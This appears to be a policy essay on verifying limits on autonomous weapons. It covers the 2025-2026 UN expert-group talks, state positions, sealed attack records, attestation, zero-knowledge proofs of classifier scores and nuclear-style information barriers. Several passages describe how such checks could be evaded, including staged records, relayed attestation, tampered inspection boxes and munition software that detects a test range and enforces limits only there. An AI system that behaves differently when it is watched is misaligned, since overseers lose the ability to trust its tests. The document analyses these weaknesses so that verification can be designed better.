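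An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came close to a list of operational restrictions. Its measures for states included limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements". The last of these would cover the munition's unwritten limit of one dive, which the re-attack mode removed. The measures also included tests with realistic simulations, and a legal review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Retraining a classifier could well count as such a modification.

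The text then lost several provisions. By July, it no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore this limit, because a bus that carries soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it. On 3 September, the chair deleted a paragraph that dealt with manufacture, among other things, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

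The adopted report apparently also dropped the review of modified weapons. At a meeting the following week, France listed it among the missing subjects, along with the technical details of testing and limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission parameters. The US delegation said the group had lacked the time to agree on "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed". Both statements are in the United Nations' transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which was made by speech recognition and is not an official record. The agreed text therefore seems to have no specific rule that applies when a new software version replaces an old one.

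The group did agree on which weapons it was talking about. According to the United Nations, the chair recorded that the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. A dual-mode Brimstone would probably fit the description even if orders forbade crews to use its autonomous mode. Defining weapons by capability closes a loophole but makes inspection harder, because inspectors can more easily see that crews do not use a mode than prove that no such mode exists. It is also unclear whether a weapon is "capable" of something that a software lock prevents.

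The December draft gave other states no right to inspect anything. It relied on national legal reviews, internal investigations of incidents and a voluntary exchange of review practices. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Any verification method acceptable to Türkiye would have to work without access to either.

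### The review conference and the positions of the main states

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Seven countries formally proposed negotiations, but the proposal failed, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV.

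The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The result in 2028 could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or another extension.

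The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and it passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023 and by 166 to 3 a year later. In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's First Committee supported a call for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement that Anews quotes. These resolutions are not binding, and several states that are developing such weapons are resisting a treaty.

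| State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules. Wants more work on the review of modified weapons, and voluntary exchanges of national practice |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Wants each state to choose its own forms of human control |
| China | Supports further rules within the convention, by consensus |
| India | Wants longer deliberation, and a forum to compare how states apply the agreed elements |
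| Britain | Wants a way forward with broad support, within the convention |
| France | Would accept negotiations, but also a weaker mandate if others insist |
| Israel | Opposed the proposal for binding rules |
| Türkiye | Opposes any step towards a binding instrument |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules |

Most of these positions come from statements at the September meetings. Israel's comes from a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Even if they are right, other states would have no way to tell whether a particular weapon complied with that law.

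### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

The most detailed public proposal gives up on checking weapons in advance and checks attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed it for a treaty that would require a human decision for every attack, with a few exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. It would work as follows:

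1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and commander were, using codes on physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The state keeps the part of this recording around the attack. No one else sees it.
3. A "glass box" on the console, with hardware and software that are open to everyone, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the attack command.
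4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, download the hashes and check that the boxes work.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the recording and calculates its hash again.

A match proves that nobody has altered the recording since the console sealed it. The order of the two times shows that the command came before the shot, and the console's hash in the weapon's box shows that the console and the weapon were in contact.

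Altmann later added that the organisation could also choose attacks at random and might wait up to about a year so that the recordings would no longer help an enemy. Clues that could prompt a targeted request would include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

The hypothetical munition chooses its own targets, so their treaty would ban it. States that allowed such weapons within limits could use the same boxes to seal different records, such as the authorisation, the boundary file, the hash of the software manifest, and the time and place at which the munition began its dive. An inspector could then check whether the crater lies inside the sealed boundary.

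### Missing and staged records

Random requests work well only against frequent violations. If the organisation requests k records out of N, and v of the N attacks broke the rules, the chance of finding at least one violation is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵛ.

With 1,000 attacks, 10 violations and 50 requests, that is 40%. To reach 95%, the organisation would need about 260 records.

This assumes that a state seals honest records of its own violations. A state that wanted to hide ten attacks could use weapons it never registered, and then no sample would include those attacks. The organisation could compare the munitions that left a depot with the hashes it received, but hashes would also be missing for munitions lost to crashes and enemy fire. If 50 in every 1,000 munitions are normally lost before they attack, ten more would hardly stand out. Outside evidence, such as a witness's video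 of a strike with no matching record, would be more useful.

A staged record is harder to expose. Software could choose the target and a soldier could press the button on cue, which would produce a genuine video, a genuine command and a matching hash. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Proving that the person made a decision is even harder.

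A weapon that destroys itself also destroys its glass box and log, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the control station before the attack. If a jammer then cuts the link when a drone with terminal guidance is 500 metres from its target, an inspector could confirm which vehicle the pilot selected but not which one the drone hit.

The scheme also leaks a little more than its designers claim. Each hash comes with a readable time, so a thief who stole the database would learn how many attacks a state made and when, not only see the "strings of gibberish" the designers describe. A state also cannot black out part of a recording without changing its hash. To release selected details, it would need to hash each item separately, adding a random number to the short ones first. Without the random number, anyone who had the hash of a position could try all one million 10-metre squares in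 a 10 km box until one matched.

Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. He also acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how states might cheat.

### Attestation and demonstrations for a foreign inspector

Attestation could show an inspector that a munition runs the same code as one tested a year earlier, without revealing the code. But even if the inspector trusted the host's chip, the host could rig a munition to forward each attestation request to an approved one in the next room and return its response. The inspector could make this harder by choosing the munition at random and running the attestation in a room that blocks radio signals.

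If the chip had a counter that went up with every code change, an inspector could tell on the next visit whether the host had loaded different code since the last one, but not what that code was. This would work only if the host left the chip in place, so the inspector would also need a tamper-evident seal.

Mission settings change too often to check in this way. The inspector could instead check a limit set in the code, such as the 20 km maximum for boxes suggested earlier. The host loads a 30 km box in front of the inspector, the munition rejects it, and attestation records the hash of the code that rejected it. If the hash is the same a year later, the limit is too, and the inspector never needs to see a real mission file.

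A demonstration alone is weaker evidence because the software may be able to detect a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory test and reduced emissions only then. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A munition tracks its own position, so its software could easily detect a test range and enforce a boundary only there. The inspector should choose the place, the time and the individual munition, though few host states would let a foreign inspector decide where a live warhead flies.

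### Cryptographic proof of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the classifier, which resembles a hash of its internal numbers. The developer then proves that the committed classifier gives a particular image a score of, say, 0.93. The inspector can check the proof without having the classifier.

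Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the model. In 2021, a system called zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million parameters, though checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. In 2025, the company Polyhedra reported a proving time of about 2.2 seconds for a similar network. In 2024, the zkLLM system took up to 15 minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may well need less computing.

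At 2.2 seconds per image, proving the scores of every image would take 11 hours for a munition that examined ten images a second for 30 minutes. The munition could not do this in flight, but if it had transmitted the few images that led to a dive, a computer on the ground could prove their scores later.

These proofs might be more useful for tests between rival states. An inspector brings 10,000 images of forbidden objects, and the developer proves how many the committed classifier would label as targets, which takes about six hours. With proofs for both versions, the developer could also prove how many errors are new without revealing which images caused them. This would keep the classifier and its weaknesses hidden from a possible enemy.

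The proof shows that a particular model produced an output from a particular image, but it does not show that the image came from the munition's camera or that the munition in the air carried that model. Proof systems also usually round a model's numbers, so a score close to the 0.90 threshold in the proof could fall on the other side of it in the fielded version.

### Limits in hardware

Some restrictions could depend on parts that software cannot override. A battery that lasts 30 minutes enforces a time limit, and an inspector can measure its capacity. A mechanical timer that cuts power to the fuze would enforce the limit more precisely. If a munition has no camera or other seeker, no software update will enable it to search for targets.

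Hardware limits are usually crude. At 50 metres per second, a munition with a 30-minute battery can fly 90 km, so the battery would not keep it inside a 10 km box. No simple component can tell a radar vehicle from a lorry. The owner can also replace parts, as Britain did when it gave Brimstone a longer-lasting battery. But refitting a thousand munitions takes time and workers, and leaves evidence that a software update would not.

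### The nuclear precedent

Inspectors of nuclear weapons have a similar problem, because a measurement precise enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design. In the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002), the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on an "information barrier", a sealed computer between the radiation detector and the inspector. It shows only a green or red light, for example to indicate whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together.

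The host fears that such a box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that it will always show green. Specialists call the inspector's concern the authentication problem. To address it, the two sides can build several identical boxes from a simple design that both understand. The inspector then randomly picks some to take apart and another to use.

Suppose there are ten boxes and the host has tampered with some of them. If the inspector dismantles one, the host's best strategy is to tamper with five, which gives a chance of

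5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%

that the inspector uses a bad box after dismantling a good one. If the inspector dismantles three, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. Both figures assume that the inspector would recognise tampering, which is more realistic for a simple circuit than for a modern processor.

Glass boxes and the computers that read attestation chips could go through the same procedure. The precedent is less helpful for the weapon itself, because a software update cannot change the radiation that plutonium emits, whereas a 30-minute limit in code has no physical signature. The political record is not encouraging either, since the Trilateral Initiative ended without any state putting its system into use.

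### Export versions

A seller may restrict the version it exports. BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed by India and Russia, originally had an official range of 290 km, just under the 300 km threshold in the export rules that Russia followed. After India joined the group of states behind those rules in 2016, the developers extended the range. A neighbour that had planned around the original limit would have had to revise its plans.

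The seller of an autonomous weapon might lock its fully autonomous mode or build in a map of places where it will not attack. The seller wants assurance that the buyer has not removed the restriction, while the buyer wants assurance that the seller has not added other restrictions or an off switch that the contract does not mention. The White House memorandum of June 2026 is meant to rule out such switches in AI systems that US forces depend on, and foreign customers have the same reason to object to them.

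A buyer can check far more than a treaty inspector, because it can take munitions apart and fire as many as it can afford. Its engineers could also read the source code at the seller's premises, compile it themselves and compare the compiled file's hash with that of the delivered file. Without the code, tests cannot rule out a hidden off switch. If the switch responds to a secret 64-bit number, trying all of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

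The buyer would still have to test the classifier on its own images after every update, because an update that improves the classifier on the seller's terrain could make it worse on the buyer's.

States are not close to agreeing on export rules for these weapons. The December draft included a provision against transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, but it was probably in the paragraph the chair deleted in September. Armenia told the group that it would have welcomed a reference to transfers and to the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

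### Whether partial checks are worth having

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann). This is a bigger problem for software than for most weapons because a state could remove a restriction from its whole fleet overnight, leaving a rival that had kept its own restrictions no time to respond. Partial checks might make this worse if they made the rival less cautious. The commission still recommended looking for technical means of verification.

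Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect some bans that have no verification, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But those weapons offered limited advantages. If AI guidance raises a drone brigade's hit rate as much as its sellers claim, states will be far more tempted to cheat.

Gubrud and Altmann's other reply, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concerns scale. They argue that records, inspections and national intelligence together would deter cheating, because intelligence should reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a strategic threat. This is plausible for a new class of armed ship, but much less so for a guidance module that a small firm can fit to existing drones.

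Many restrictions fail by accident, although both sides of this argument assume a state that wants to cheat. When the failure is accidental, the inspected state has as much reason as anyone to find the fault. If it let a neighbour supply test images, for instance, it might learn of 50 errors that its developer had missed. Partial checks are much more reliable in such cases because nobody is trying to defeat them.

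Voluntary measures also need no treaty. In September, the US delegation proposed that states exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons, as a way to build confidence. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily sealing records of attacks, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A state accused of an unlawful strike could then produce its record and show that it had not altered it since the day of the attack. The state could still release only the records that helped its case, but if it had promised to seal them all, a refusal to open one would be hard to explain.
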